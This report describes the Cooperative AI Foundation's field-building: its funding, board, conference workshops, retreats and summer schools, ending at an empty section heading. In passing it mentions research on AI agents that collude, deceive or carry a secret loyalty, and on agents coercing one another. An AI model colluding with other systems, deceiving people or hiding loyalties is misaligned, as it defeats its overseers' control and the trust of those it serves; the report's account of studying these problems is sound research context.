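# How the Cooperative AI Foundation builds its research field: workshops, summer schools, fellowships, grants and contests

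## What cooperative AI is and how the foundation came to fund it

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity, set up in 2021, that tries to create a research field called cooperative AI. Researchers in this field study how AI systems can help agents, human or artificial, reach outcomes that leave them jointly better off. The foundation gives grants to university laboratories, runs a summer school and a retreat for senior researchers, pays for doctoral fellowships and has organised two contests for cooperating agents. Almost all of its money comes from one donor.

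Spending of this kind is known as field-building. It aims to increase the number and skill of the people working on a subject, and the connections between them, rather than to produce one result. This makes it hard to judge. A funder can tell whether a grant for a proof produced the proof, but the results of field-building may take ten years to appear and may come from people who might have taken up the subject anyway.

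### A dilemma at a loading dock

Suppose two delivery firms share a loading dock, and each has an AI agent that books slots for the coming week. An agent can book only what its firm needs, or it can pad the booking with spare slots in case of delays. If both book honestly, each firm saves £3,000 over the week. If only one pads, its firm saves £5,000, while the other firm finds the dock full and saves nothing. If both pad, many slots stand empty and each firm saves £1,000.

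| Savings in £ thousands | B books honestly | B pads |
|---|---|---|
| **A books honestly** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A pads** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B is honest, A gets 5 by padding instead of 3. If B pads, A gets 1 by padding instead of 0. A therefore does better by padding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two competent agents, each doing what its owner wants, end up with a total of 2 when they could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An engineer testing either agent alone would find no fault, and a cleverer agent would only work out sooner that it should pad.

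The dock is a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' goals differ but do not wholly conflict, so they can gain by cooperating but may fail to do so. Chess is not a mixed-motive setting, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Neither is two robots carrying a table, because they share a goal and only have to coordinate. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that gave the field its name and agenda, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected much research to stay focused on problems where the parties share a goal. They called for more work on mixed motives, which raise problems of trust, deception and broken promises. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus had argued for the same thing in 1997.

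### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the skills that cooperation needs under four names: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each does something different at the dock.

Understanding means grasping other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities. If the two agents meet every week, A's agent can be honest when B's agent is honest and pad its bookings when B's agent does, which gives B a reason to be honest. But this works only if A's agent can tell whether a large booking is padded or reflects a busy week. One misreading can lead the agents to retaliate against each other for months, keeping both firms at £1,000.

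Communication covers building a shared language and overcoming mistrust and deceit. In a one-off encounter, telling each other what their firms need would not change the outcome for the agents, because an agent that intends to pad has an incentive to promise that it won't.

Agents therefore need commitment, a way of binding themselves to a deal so that the temptation to break it no longer matters. For example, each agent could let a program make its booking. The program books honestly if the other agent uses the same program, and pads the booking otherwise. If A uses the program, B earns 3 by using it too and at most 1 by staying out. The paper lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware among the ways to make such commitments.

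Institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems, change the game from outside. If the dock's owner fines firms more than £2,000 for padding, honest booking becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does.

Dafoe and colleagues give two examples, one small and one very large. A self-driving car may want to cross several lanes of busy traffic, but another car will make room only if the first commits to keep moving and not settle in front of it. In a pandemic, countries gain from reporting outbreaks early and sharing supplies, but each comes under great pressure to drop such agreements once the crisis arrives. Dafoe and colleagues used the pandemic example to show how large the gains could eventually be, though they did not expect the field to start with pandemics.

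The same skills can also be used to do harm. Our two firms could use their commitment program to keep a third firm out of the dock. Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to exclusion, collusion and coercion, and concede that learning to cooperate can be hard to disentangle from learning to coerce. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise says on its website that an agent that understands others well can deceive them, and that an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. It therefore aims for "differential progress", which means funding work that advances cooperative skills faster than the skills that serve both purposes. That aim is sensible, but because the two kinds of learning can be hard to disentangle, probably nobody yet has a reliable way to sort research proposals by it. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation writes of learning to "control" cooperation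 and not simply to encourage it, because some cooperation between AI systems would be unwelcome.

The foundation also often uses the term "cooperative intelligence", which means an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. The foundation tried to test for it in its 2023 contest. Its everyday definitions are looser. In its accounts it refers to "methods" for achieving cooperation, and on its website to "skills", which it says need further research to define. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that without a technically precise scope the term would gather an "amorphous cloud of meaning". Five years later, in the spring 2026 job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation's trustees acknowledged that even their basic understanding of what cooperative AI means might have to change. Any measure of the field's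 growth therefore depends on what is counted as part of it.

### From a paper to a charity

The 2020 paper went through more than a year of drafts, starting in August 2019, and was finished for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of its eight authors had posts at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, then worked at the University of Oxford. They acknowledged earlier research. Computer scientists had studied interacting agents since the 1970s, and the paper cites decades of work on auctions, negotiation and disaster response. The authors were betting that specific conversations between existing areas would be productive. They said they chose the name "cooperative AI" because labels such as "game theory" or "multi-agent AI" don't show what the research is for.

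Dafoe and several co-authors then presented the argument to a general scientific readership in "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", published in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. According to an early description still on a jobs site, Impactpool's *CAIF*, the commentary also announced the foundation and an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The donor has since changed its name twice, first to Polaris, as listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023), and then to its present name, Macroscopic Ventures, as given in EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

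The EA Forum entry calls the $15 million a grant and an endowment. The foundation calls it a commitment, which is more accurate because the foundation's accounts show the money arriving in yearly instalments.

The founders incorporated a company on 30 June 2021, and the foundation became a registered charity on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. It began funding before it was a charity. The first award on its list of grants, $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, runs from 2021.

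### Income and spending

The first period in the regulator's figures (Charity Commission, *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*) is labelled "2022" but covers only July to December, because in April 2023 the foundation moved the end of its accounting year from June to December. The exact sums below come from the foundation's audited accounts.

| Period | Income | Spending | Funds at end | Average staff |
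|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 | 3 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 | 5 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 | 6 |

The foundation's total spending fell by about a quarter in 2024 because grants fell, from 77% of spending to 59%. Spending on its own activities, mainly staff and events, nearly doubled to £683,843. Grant spending can vary sharply from year to year because the foundation normally records the full amount of a grant in the year it makes the offer, even if the project lasts several years.

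In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, the trustees expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if enough good proposals came in. They committed about £1.03 million and ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve, against a policy minimum of roughly £150,000. A lack of money therefore probably didn't hold the field back that year. Too few proposals met the foundation's standards, which is a fair argument for spending on people and training as well as on projects.

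It is harder to establish how much more money is to come. In the 2023 accounts, the trustees describe that year's £1,948,409 as one instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists $3.0 million as the 2024 instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation recorded that $3.0 million as about £2.36 million, a rate of $1.27 to the pound. At that rate £8.95 million is $11.4 million, so the two reports are almost certainly describing the same commitment in different currencies.

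The trustees do not explain in either report how the $11.4 million relates to the original $15 million. It is probably part of that sum, since the foundation still cited $15 million as its backing in 2026 and mentions no second gift. The four years end in 2025 if the first instalment was the income of late 2022, and in 2026 if it was the income of 2023. The sums are consistent with either date. In both cases the commitment is near its end, and the 2026 advertisement for a chief executive lists "building a diversified funding base" among the duties.

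The foundation has filed accounts to 31 December 2025 at Companies House, according to a company-data site's entry for *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. The Charity Commission's financial history for the foundation still ends at 2024.

### Who steers it

The trustees set strategy, appoint the executives and, under the rules in the 2024 accounts, make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, so who they are affects how the field develops. The five founding trustees were Dafoe, who was chair; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; Gillian Hadfield, who now holds posts in government and policy and in computer science at Johns Hopkins University; and R. Donnelly.

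Most of that board turned over in 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March. On 15 May, Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, though Dafoe remained a trustee, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board. Donnelly left on 6 June, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined the same day. Horvitz was still a trustee when the board approved the 2024 accounts that July, but the Charity Commission's current register, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, does not list him. The newest member is Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, appointed on 2 October. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, describe him as an author of two papers that launched the field.

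Dafoe has meanwhile moved to Google DeepMind as well, so the board of five has two people from that laboratory, one from the donor, and none from Anthropic or Microsoft. The seven advisers add a little breadth. They include Noam Brown of OpenAI and professors at Oxford, Waterloo, Washington and Carnegie Mellon, one of whom, Conitzer, holds the first grant on the list. But three of the seven also wrote the 2020 paper, and five of its eight authors now help to guide the foundation as trustees or advisers. In the paper, the eight described themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Hadfield and Tang bring experience in law and government. The foundation's plan depends on reaching other disciplines and other companies, but its leadership remains close to the group and field it started with.

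### The plan

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts, the trustees describe their strategy as a set of "pathways". Grants pay for research now. Retreats and conference events connect senior researchers, while a summer school, fellowships and an online curriculum bring in junior ones. Research agendas and reports give both groups an agreed list of problems. Together, these activities are meant to enlarge the field, which should then supply ideas and experts to AI laboratories, governments and other funders, so that the systems people use cooperate better.

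The argument for starting with research is that the subject is neglected. In the 2024 strategy, the foundation's two directors argue that universities, AI companies and governments all pay it too little attention, and that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity goes into interactions between AI systems. They add that systems that are safe on their own can still do harm together, as in the mild case of the loading dock.

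Some links in this chain can be checked early. Anyone can count attendees, applicants and grants within a year or two, and check within perhaps four years whether funded projects produced papers and whether summer-school students went on to doctorates in the subject. There are also a few early signs of effects further along the chain. The foundation reports that a majority of its additions on multi-agent risk went into later drafts of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI. In June 2026 it also launched a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). The fund brings in money from outside the original donor, but it is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because Google DeepMind already had two researchers on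 the foundation's board and companies about to release millions of interacting agents have their own reasons to study them.

The link between the programmes and the larger field is the hardest to see. On its website, the foundation says that it gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that would have been unlikely without its support. This is the right standard, but a demanding one, because it concerns the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme, which attendance figures don't measure. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, writes that the foundation's interventions typically take years to produce measurable impact, so the report deals mostly with activities and the reasons for expecting them to work.

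Work that takes years to produce results was easier to defend in 2021. A student who joined the first fellowship cohort at the start of a doctorate may not finish until 2028 or later. By the spring of 2026, the foundation was writing of "much shorter timelines" for advanced agents entering society than it had expected, and it acknowledged that its activities and research priorities might have to change. In September 2026 it named its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at Britain's AI Security Institute, to start in October. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) quotes Hadfield calling this the moment for the foundation "to accelerate and scale its efforts".

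## Workshops at machine learning conferences and retreats for senior researchers

Nine researchers held the first public event on cooperative AI, a one-day workshop at NeurIPS, on 12 December 2020, six months before the foundation existed. A second team held another on 14 December 2021, with the foundation among the sponsors. Both were held online because of the pandemic. Since then the foundation has mostly held smaller meetings, many by invitation.

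### How a NeurIPS workshop works

NeurIPS has a main programme of papers selected through a long and competitive review. It also hosts dozens of workshops, each with its own organisers, subject and call for papers. For the 2020 workshop, authors had until 2 October to submit up to eight pages. The review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Forty-nine people reviewed the papers in four weeks. Fourteen of them also had papers in the workshop, which is common when an area is small.

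The organisers put the accepted papers online, but the papers were non-archival, meaning that they did not count as formal publications and authors could still submit the same work to a conference or journal. On the day, five invited speakers answered questions about half-hour talks they had recorded in advance. Authors then spent an hour presenting posters in GatherTown, a website where visitors move around a map and talk by video to whoever is nearby. A panel discussed open questions for 45 minutes, and authors gave short talks on four selected papers.

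Conference workshops suit a young field because the conference supplies the audience, so a few volunteers can run one with little money. Researchers can show unfinished work to people who know the subject and still publish it elsewhere later, which particularly helps economists and political scientists, whose careers depend on journals. A call for papers also gives scattered researchers a common name for their work.

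Workshops give researchers few reasons to change subject, because a workshop paper counts for little with hiring committees and a workshop pays nobody's salary. Researchers can also easily submit work they would have done anyway. For example, the 2020 call listed ten topics, "broadly construed", and the organisers accepted a paper on comparing reward functions, a problem that arises even with a single agent.

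### From the first workshop to the second

In *Cooperative AI*, the workshop's entry in the NeurIPS programme, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) said they planned to bring together "scholars from diverse backgrounds". The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the sponsors as DeepMind, the machine learning charity Knowledge 4 All and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for companies, universities and civil society groups. Dafoe and Thore Graepel opened the day by presenting "Open Problems in Cooperative AI".

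Four of the nine organisers (Amodei, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz) became founding trustees of the foundation the following June. Graepel joined the board in 2025, and Vincent Conitzer and Kate Larson are now advisers. A new team of five organised the second workshop, and four of them (Noam Brown, Jakob Foerster, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques) are now advisers too. The workshops probably did much to form the foundation, since eleven of their fourteen organisers later helped guide it.

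The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) lists two themes for the second workshop. One was how to give AI systems reasons to cooperate when their interests differ. The other was how to coordinate when everyone already wants to, including "zero-shot coordination", in which an agent must work with partners it has never met. Dafoe and colleagues had asked for more work on mixed motives, but the organisers gave half of the agenda to shared goals, which they defended as a "stepping stone" towards full cooperative AI.

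The 2021 organisers also added a mentorship scheme. Junior researchers who planned to submit a paper could sign up to be paired with a senior researcher with relevant expertise, who would comment on the method and the draft by email and in a call. Anyone in the first three years of a doctorate could apply, and people from underrepresented groups had priority if there were too few mentors. This mattered because a student whose supervisor works in another field may have nobody to ask what a machine learning paper should look like. The programme does not record how many pairs formed or how many of their papers were accepted.

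### Speakers and papers by discipline

The table counts each speaker and panellist under the post or field of work given in the programme. It includes panel chairs but leaves out organisers who only gave opening or closing remarks or chaired questions.

| | Computer science and machine learning | AI ethics | Law and social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020 invited speakers** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **2020 panel** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
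| **2021 invited speakers** | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **2021 panel** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two people each year came from law and social science. In 2020 they were Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Toronto, who spoke on the "normative infrastructure" of cooperation, and James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on conflict and cooperation between and within states. The title of Fearon's talk distinguished "game play" from "game design". At the loading dock, game play is choosing how to book under the existing rules, and game design is deciding whether there should be a fine for padding.

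In 2021 the speakers and panelists from outside computer science were Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics, who spoke on cultural evolution, and Dafoe, who trained as a political scientist and sat on the panel. A broader count that included computer scientists working on economic questions would add Ariel Procaccia and Nika Haghtalab, who work on fair division and economic incentives.

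However, Hadfield and Dafoe had helped to start the effort, so that leaves one social scientist a year from outside the founding group. Neither Fearon nor Muthukrishna appears among the foundation's later trustees, advisers or seminar speakers. Muthukrishna's subject did come up again. One of the four best papers in 2021 was about how knowledge grows across generations, and in April 2022 Hughes gave a seminar on cultural evolution as a way of producing cooperative AI. Hughes had helped to organise the workshop and had chaired Muthukrishna's question session. Muthukrishna's talk may have influenced him, but it is at least as likely that the organisers invited Muthukrishna because they were already interested in the subject.

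The organisers accepted 24 papers in 2020 and 35 in 2021, including the four singled out each year. The next table sorts each paper under the main subject in its title. Several papers could go under two headings, so small differences mean little.

| Main subject | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory, bargaining, voting and incentives | 10 | 8 |
| Learning goals from people | 5 | 3 |
| People working with AI systems or robots | 4 | 8 |
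| AI agents learning or coordinating with each other | 4 | 14 |
| Cooperation and culture in human groups | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **35** |

The share of papers on game theory and related subjects fell from 42% to 23%, while the share on AI agents learning or coordinating with each other rose from 17% to 40%. The workshop moved closer to ordinary machine learning as it grew. In 2020, four of the ten game theory papers came from overlapping teams around two computer scientists, Tuomas Sandholm and Nicola Gatti, so a game theory paper was not necessarily written by an economist.

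### Whether the workshops prompted new work

One of the 2020 papers was "Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search", by Jonathan Gray, Adam Lerer, Anton Bakhtin and Noam Brown. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over Europe and need each other's help to advance. In the "no-press" version they may not talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. The paper fits the workshop's subject very well, but the workshop almost certainly displayed the work without causing it, because a program that plays such a game as well as people do takes far longer to build than a call for papers stays open.

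The same is probably true of a 2021 paper on traffic conflicts by Atrisha Sarkar, Kate Larson and Krzysztof Czarnecki. They studied how a self-driving car should deal with road users who behave in complex and varied ways. In slides from a 2025 talk at the University of Waterloo, Larson lists the workshop alongside papers at two larger conferences, AAAI 2022 and AAMAS 2023. AAAI met about two months after the workshop and takes months to review papers, so the project must already have been well under way.

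"Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI", by Julian Stastny and five co-authors, is more likely to be work that the new field prompted. It concerns agents that all want to cooperate but disagree about what a fair deal is. At the dock, for instance, one agent might think the firms should get equal numbers of slots, while the other thinks slots should depend on the number of deliveries. They may fail to agree even though neither wants to cheat. Stastny and colleagues argued that the usual methods of training agents to cooperate fail in such cases, and proposed agents that can adapt to more than one norm.

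Their paper is the only one of the 59 with "Cooperative AI" in its title. Two of its co-authors were Dafoe, who was already a trustee, and Jesse Clifton, who gave a seminar for the foundation the following March and is now also a trustee. The paper is therefore good evidence that the founding circle was producing research under the new name, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone else was.

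The 2021 organisers barred papers that the main NeurIPS conference had accepted that year, or that any of five other large AI conferences had accepted before. Authors could still submit finished work that no conference had accepted yet.

The workshops showed two modest signs of growth. Only twelve authors had papers in both years, and 26 of the 35 papers in 2021 had no author from the year before, so the second call reached new people. The first workshop also seems to have led some participants to become more involved. Brown took part with the Diplomacy paper in 2020, helped to organise the 2021 workshop and later became an adviser. Neither programme lists the number of submissions or the size of the audience, so it is hard to judge interest beyond those who took part.

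### Conference events after 2021

The series stopped after two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* page lists no NeurIPS workshop after 2021, although the foundation still states elsewhere on its website that it intends to keep organising workshops at NeurIPS and three other conferences. In its 2023 accounts, it again planned to host workshops at AI conferences.

The foundation does not explain the change in its accounts or on its events page. The most likely reason in 2022 is a lack of staff, since the foundation had only about three employees. In 2023 and 2024 it held its two contests at NeurIPS instead, and at the first it also held a panel of cooperative AI researchers. It decided in 2023 to concentrate on its own research grants, and it put off paying for other people's workshops.

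If the contests did replace the workshops, the foundation gave up a way for researchers who don't code to take part. A political scientist like Fearon could have submitted an eight-page paper to the 2020 workshop, but could hardly have entered a contest for AI agents without a programmer, because entries require working code.

The foundation's later events at or near conferences have been more informal. At ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, it hosted a social with the Institute for Decentralized AI. According to ICLR, this was a gathering with drinks for people working on multi-agent systems, mechanism design and AI safety. The foundation also held a reception at the House of Lords in December 2025 for the speakers at a policy conference, according to its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025).

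The closest thing to a revival was a workshop on AI and democracy in Seoul on 5 July 2026, which the foundation ran with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. It was a satellite of ICML, a third machine learning conference, so it took place alongside the conference but was not part of its programme. The Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* page describes sessions on tools for public deliberation and on the concentration of power.

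Roughly fifty people came, including AI researchers, people who build deliberation tools and people who work on democratic institutions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026). One team presented Habermolt, a debate system in which an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them online, while the user reads along and corrects it. *Supercooperation* names Audrey Tang, one of the foundation's trustees, as one of Habermolt's most active users.

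At the end of the day, the participants voted on 33 statements. They agreed most widely with a prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation will fail under the incentives of real politics. This is striking because many of the participants build or study these tools.

The Seoul workshop brought in people whom the NeurIPS workshops had not reached, but it was a discussion among guests and did not produce a set of papers that newcomers could read, criticise and build on.

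### The seminars

The Cooperative AI Foundation's online seminars have had a similar gap. The foundation lists seven between January and May 2022, then none until June 2025. It has held fifteen since then, roughly one a month, most recently in November 2026. It posts the recordings on YouTube.

Most of the 2022 speakers were already close to the foundation, including Conitzer, Hadfield, Hughes and Clifton. The newer series draws on a wider group, with speakers from Cape Town, Singapore, Chicago and Tübingen, though the foundation's own staff gave three of the fifteen talks. The topics have also changed with the technology, and several recent seminars deal with agents built on language models, including whether they cooperate and how they might persuade or coerce each other. Seminars are cheap, open to anyone and useful for following the field, but people rarely join a field because of a monthly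 talk.

### The retreats

Since 2023 the foundation's main events for established researchers have been its summer retreats, which last about three days and alternate between the United States and Europe. The foundation chooses guests to suit each year's aims.

| Year | Place | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not stated | About 30 | Research priorities for the field |
| 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | 38 | Several, including governance |
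| 2025 | Planned for the UK | Not stated | How AI could help people cooperate |

A retreat can give busy people time to argue at length and find out whether they could work together, which is hard to do in an online workshop. The foundation also used its first retreat to look for advisers. In the 2023 accounts, the trustees write that conversations around the retreat widened the foundation's informal circle, and that some of these people would take official roles in 2024. The retreat may have persuaded the foundation's seven advisers to take on a formal role, but they were already involved in the field. Six had organised one of the NeurIPS workshops, and the seventh, Joel Leibo, had reviewed papers for the first workshop and co-written a paper for the second.

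In 2024 one group of guests worked on governance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's published notes, *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), report that the group wanted safety tests to cover several interacting systems, because most tests examine one system at a time. They also discussed identity tags for AI agents, which would let people trace unwanted behaviour to its source.

One of their examples concerned negotiators who are afraid to offer a compromise because their own side would see it as weakness. Each could tell an AI mediator in confidence how far they would go. If the two positions overlap, the mediator proposes a deal, and if not, it erases what it was told and neither side learns anything about the other's limits. The idea depends on both sides trusting the mediator and on neither exaggerating its demands to get a better deal. Such exaggeration is an old problem in the economics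 of bargaining, which is a good reason to include economists in the discussion.

By 2025 the retreat had moved further from machine learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* (2025) reports that guests discussed how AI could help governments find out what citizens want, and recommended starting with low-stakes trials in places such as California, Taiwan and Estonia. The Seoul workshop covered much the same subject a year later and may have replaced the retreat. The foundation's *Blog* has reports on the 2026 summer school and the Seoul workshop, but as of September 2026 it had none on a retreat that year.

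The Cooperative AI Foundation spent £249,931 on events in 2024, excluding staff pay. The retreat and the summer school together had 84 participants, so they cost at most about £3,000 per person on average, and less if the budget also covered other events. The accounts do not show the cost of a retreat alone.

The foundation reports that a majority of respondents to its survey after the 2024 retreat said the retreat had led to new projects or collaborations, and a "clear majority" said it had helped them clarify their research priorities. The foundation gives no percentages and does not say how many people replied. A majority would be at least 20 people if all 38 replied, or at least ten if half did. Tilli's summary of the impact report gives an exact figure for the summer school (74% of attendees felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field) but again only "a majority" for the retreat.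 The auditors' opinion does not cover claims of this kind.

Even a precise figure could overstate the event's effect. The foundation had picked the guests and paid for the event, which tends to make people give favorable answers. Two people who plan one project together will both report a new collaboration, so the project may be counted twice. A project that seems certain after three days in California may be dropped once people return to teaching and deadlines. Some guests would also have met at conferences anyway, since many had been working on the same problems for years.

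I find it believable that the retreats led to some projects, because bringing 38 specialists together for three days usually does. The survey can't show how many of those projects went ahead, or how many would not have happened without the retreat. The foundation could find out fairly easily by asking the same people a year later which projects they had begun, with whom, and whether they had known those collaborators before the retreat.

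## The summer schools

The foundation has run a summer school every year since 2023 for people early in their careers, while its retreats serve researchers who already have laboratories and students. About 50 people usually attend the school, for four or five days of lectures, poster sessions and group work.

| Year | Place | Dates | Participants | Fee (students / professionals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
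| 2023 | London | 16–19 July | About 50 | £249 / £499 |
| 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | 19–23 June | 46 | $350 / $700 |
| 2025 | Marlow, England | 9–13 July | More than 65 | £250 / £500 |
| 2026 | Toronto | 3–7 August | 45 | £275 / £550 |

The fee covers a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and one dinner. Participants can ask the foundation to waive the fee if their university or employer won't pay it. Since 2025, the foundation has also advertised bursaries for travel, visas and food.

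Fee waivers seem to be common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts list £7,038 in income from events. If that includes all the fees, it equals about 25 payments at the student rate, so nearly half of the 46 participants probably paid nothing. This income was less than 3% of the foundation's spending on events that year. The foundation does not publish the cost of the school alone.

Timing, like cost, can exclude people. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2024*, applicants would hear by 10 May whether they had a place at a school in California starting on 19 June, which left very little time to get an American visa. For the Marlow school, the foundation promised decisions three months ahead, citing visas.

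### From newcomers to people already in the field

In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation asked applicants for a basic grounding in AI and its mathematics. If too many people applied, it would favour those with the strongest evidence of interest, those already in graduate study or relevant work, and those from underrepresented groups. The next year's application form, the foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, required a CV and two answers of up to 200 words, one on why the applicant wanted to learn more about cooperative AI and the other on the most important challenges for the field. Most participants in Santa Cruz had just started a doctorate in a related subject or hoped to start one soon.

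For 2025 the foundation named sociology and economics alongside computer science as suitable backgrounds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2025* lists five selection criteria without giving weights: potential for impact, motivation and engagement with the subject, career stage, the applicant's view of the field's priorities, and what the applicant would add to the group.

The call also circulated outside machine learning. Shah posted it to a mailing list for multi-agent systems researchers (Shah (2025), in *Cooperative AI Summer School*). The economist Marcus Pivato forwarded it to a list on social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions (Pivato (2025), in *Cooperative AI Summer School*).

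The foundation changed the entry requirements in 2026. Its *Summer School 2026* describes an advanced programme for people "already working in or studying cooperative AI". Candidates first sent an expression of interest with something they had written in the past two years on cooperative AI or a related topic. A blog post or course essay counted as much as a published paper, but the foundation would not consider work that seemed mostly AI-generated. It then invited some candidates to apply in full, and advised those with nothing to submit to start with its online course.

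The change was fairly gradual. The 2025 page already described successful applicants as working "in or close to" the field, and an economist with an essay on bargaining could still have met the 2026 rule. But a sociologist who had only read about the subject could have applied with two short answers in 2024, while in 2026 they would have had to write something first.

The foundation had good reasons to be stricter, since it had received many more applications than it had places in both 2023 and 2024, and experienced participants can do more with a week of project work. But people who already work on cooperative AI are likely to continue with or without a summer school, so the Toronto school probably did less to enlarge the field than the earlier ones. Its value depends more on whether it helped participants choose better problems or find better collaborators.

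### Five days in Toronto

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes a week that began with talks and moved to projects in the second half. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, opened with a talk on choosing a research problem. He asked participants to consider whether more capable AI would make a problem more or less important, and whether a solution could also be used to do harm. The problems he suggested included how to detect AI systems that collude, and "agentic inequality", the gap between people with better and worse AI agents.

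Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spoke on equilibrium selection. Suppose the two firms at the loading dock have stopped padding their bookings and now have to divide the day, and both prefer the morning. If either firm takes the morning, the other does best with the afternoon. Both arrangements are equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. The firms can't tell from the game which one to expect, and if each insists on the morning, both lose. Oesterheld proposed looking for changes to such games that help the agents whichever equilibrium they would have reached. He also proposed improving how language models reason about questions such as what makes a bargain fair, which will need better tests of that reasoning.

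Three talks dealt with law and institutions:

- Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who has taught at three of the four schools, discussed finding common ground in divided groups. Language models can write new proposals that reconcile people's views, where a vote only picks from a fixed list.
- Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, asked how designers could build AI systems that follow the law, and whether very powerful systems would comply with it.
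- Tan Zhi-Xuan of the National University of Singapore considered a future in which many parties deploy many kinds of agents for different ends. Tan's proposal is to design agents that are cooperative from the start, and institutions to support them.

Zhijing Jin, also at Toronto, presented experiments on language model agents in social dilemmas. Jin examined why the agents sometimes fail to cooperate, including the roles of weak mathematical reasoning and deception. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that researchers rely too much on models of perfectly rational opponents. One alternative he presented, Policy-Space Response Oracles, keeps a pool of strategies, trains a new one to do well against a mixture of the others, adds it to the pool and repeats. This exposes an agent to many kinds of partners and rivals during training, before it encounters real ones.

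The summer schools have drawn on a wider group of speakers over time. Six of the eight speakers the foundation listed for its first school are now its advisers, but none of the six guests whose Toronto talks it describes is an adviser.

For the projects, participants formed teams and wrote a proposal for a piece of research, a policy or a tool. Cecilia Tilli, until recently one of the foundation's associate directors, led a workshop on theories of change, which set out each step between a piece of work and its intended effect so that others can see which step is weakest. Hammond later taught a session on research methods. The teams also put their plans through red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for flaws. One team asked how AI systems with a secret loyalty would behave among other agents. Another asked how well a language model voting on a person's behalf can work out what that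 person would want.

Matīss Apinis, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Akash Agrawal and Alessandro Veneri won the prize for the best project. They proposed to study bargaining in which two parties have one chance to agree and neither knows everything that matters. For example, a seller who doesn't know what a buyer can afford may ask too much and lose a sale that would have suited both. The team asked whether changing what each party knows could produce a safe Pareto improvement, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) defines as a change to a game that is certain to leave all players better off. This standard is hard to meet by changing what the parties know, because a seller who learns that the buyer can afford more may ask for more.

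The prizes are better evidence of whom the school admitted than of what it taught them, although the foundation praised the winners for drawing on ideas from across the week. Apinis, Sauerberg and Agrawal all received awards or honourable mentions for posters of their own research, and Sauerberg had written the paper on safe Pareto improvements with one of the week's speakers. According to the foundation's list of seminars, Sauerberg had spoken in its online series in March, and Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, who won the poster prize, had done so in May.

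### One participant's account

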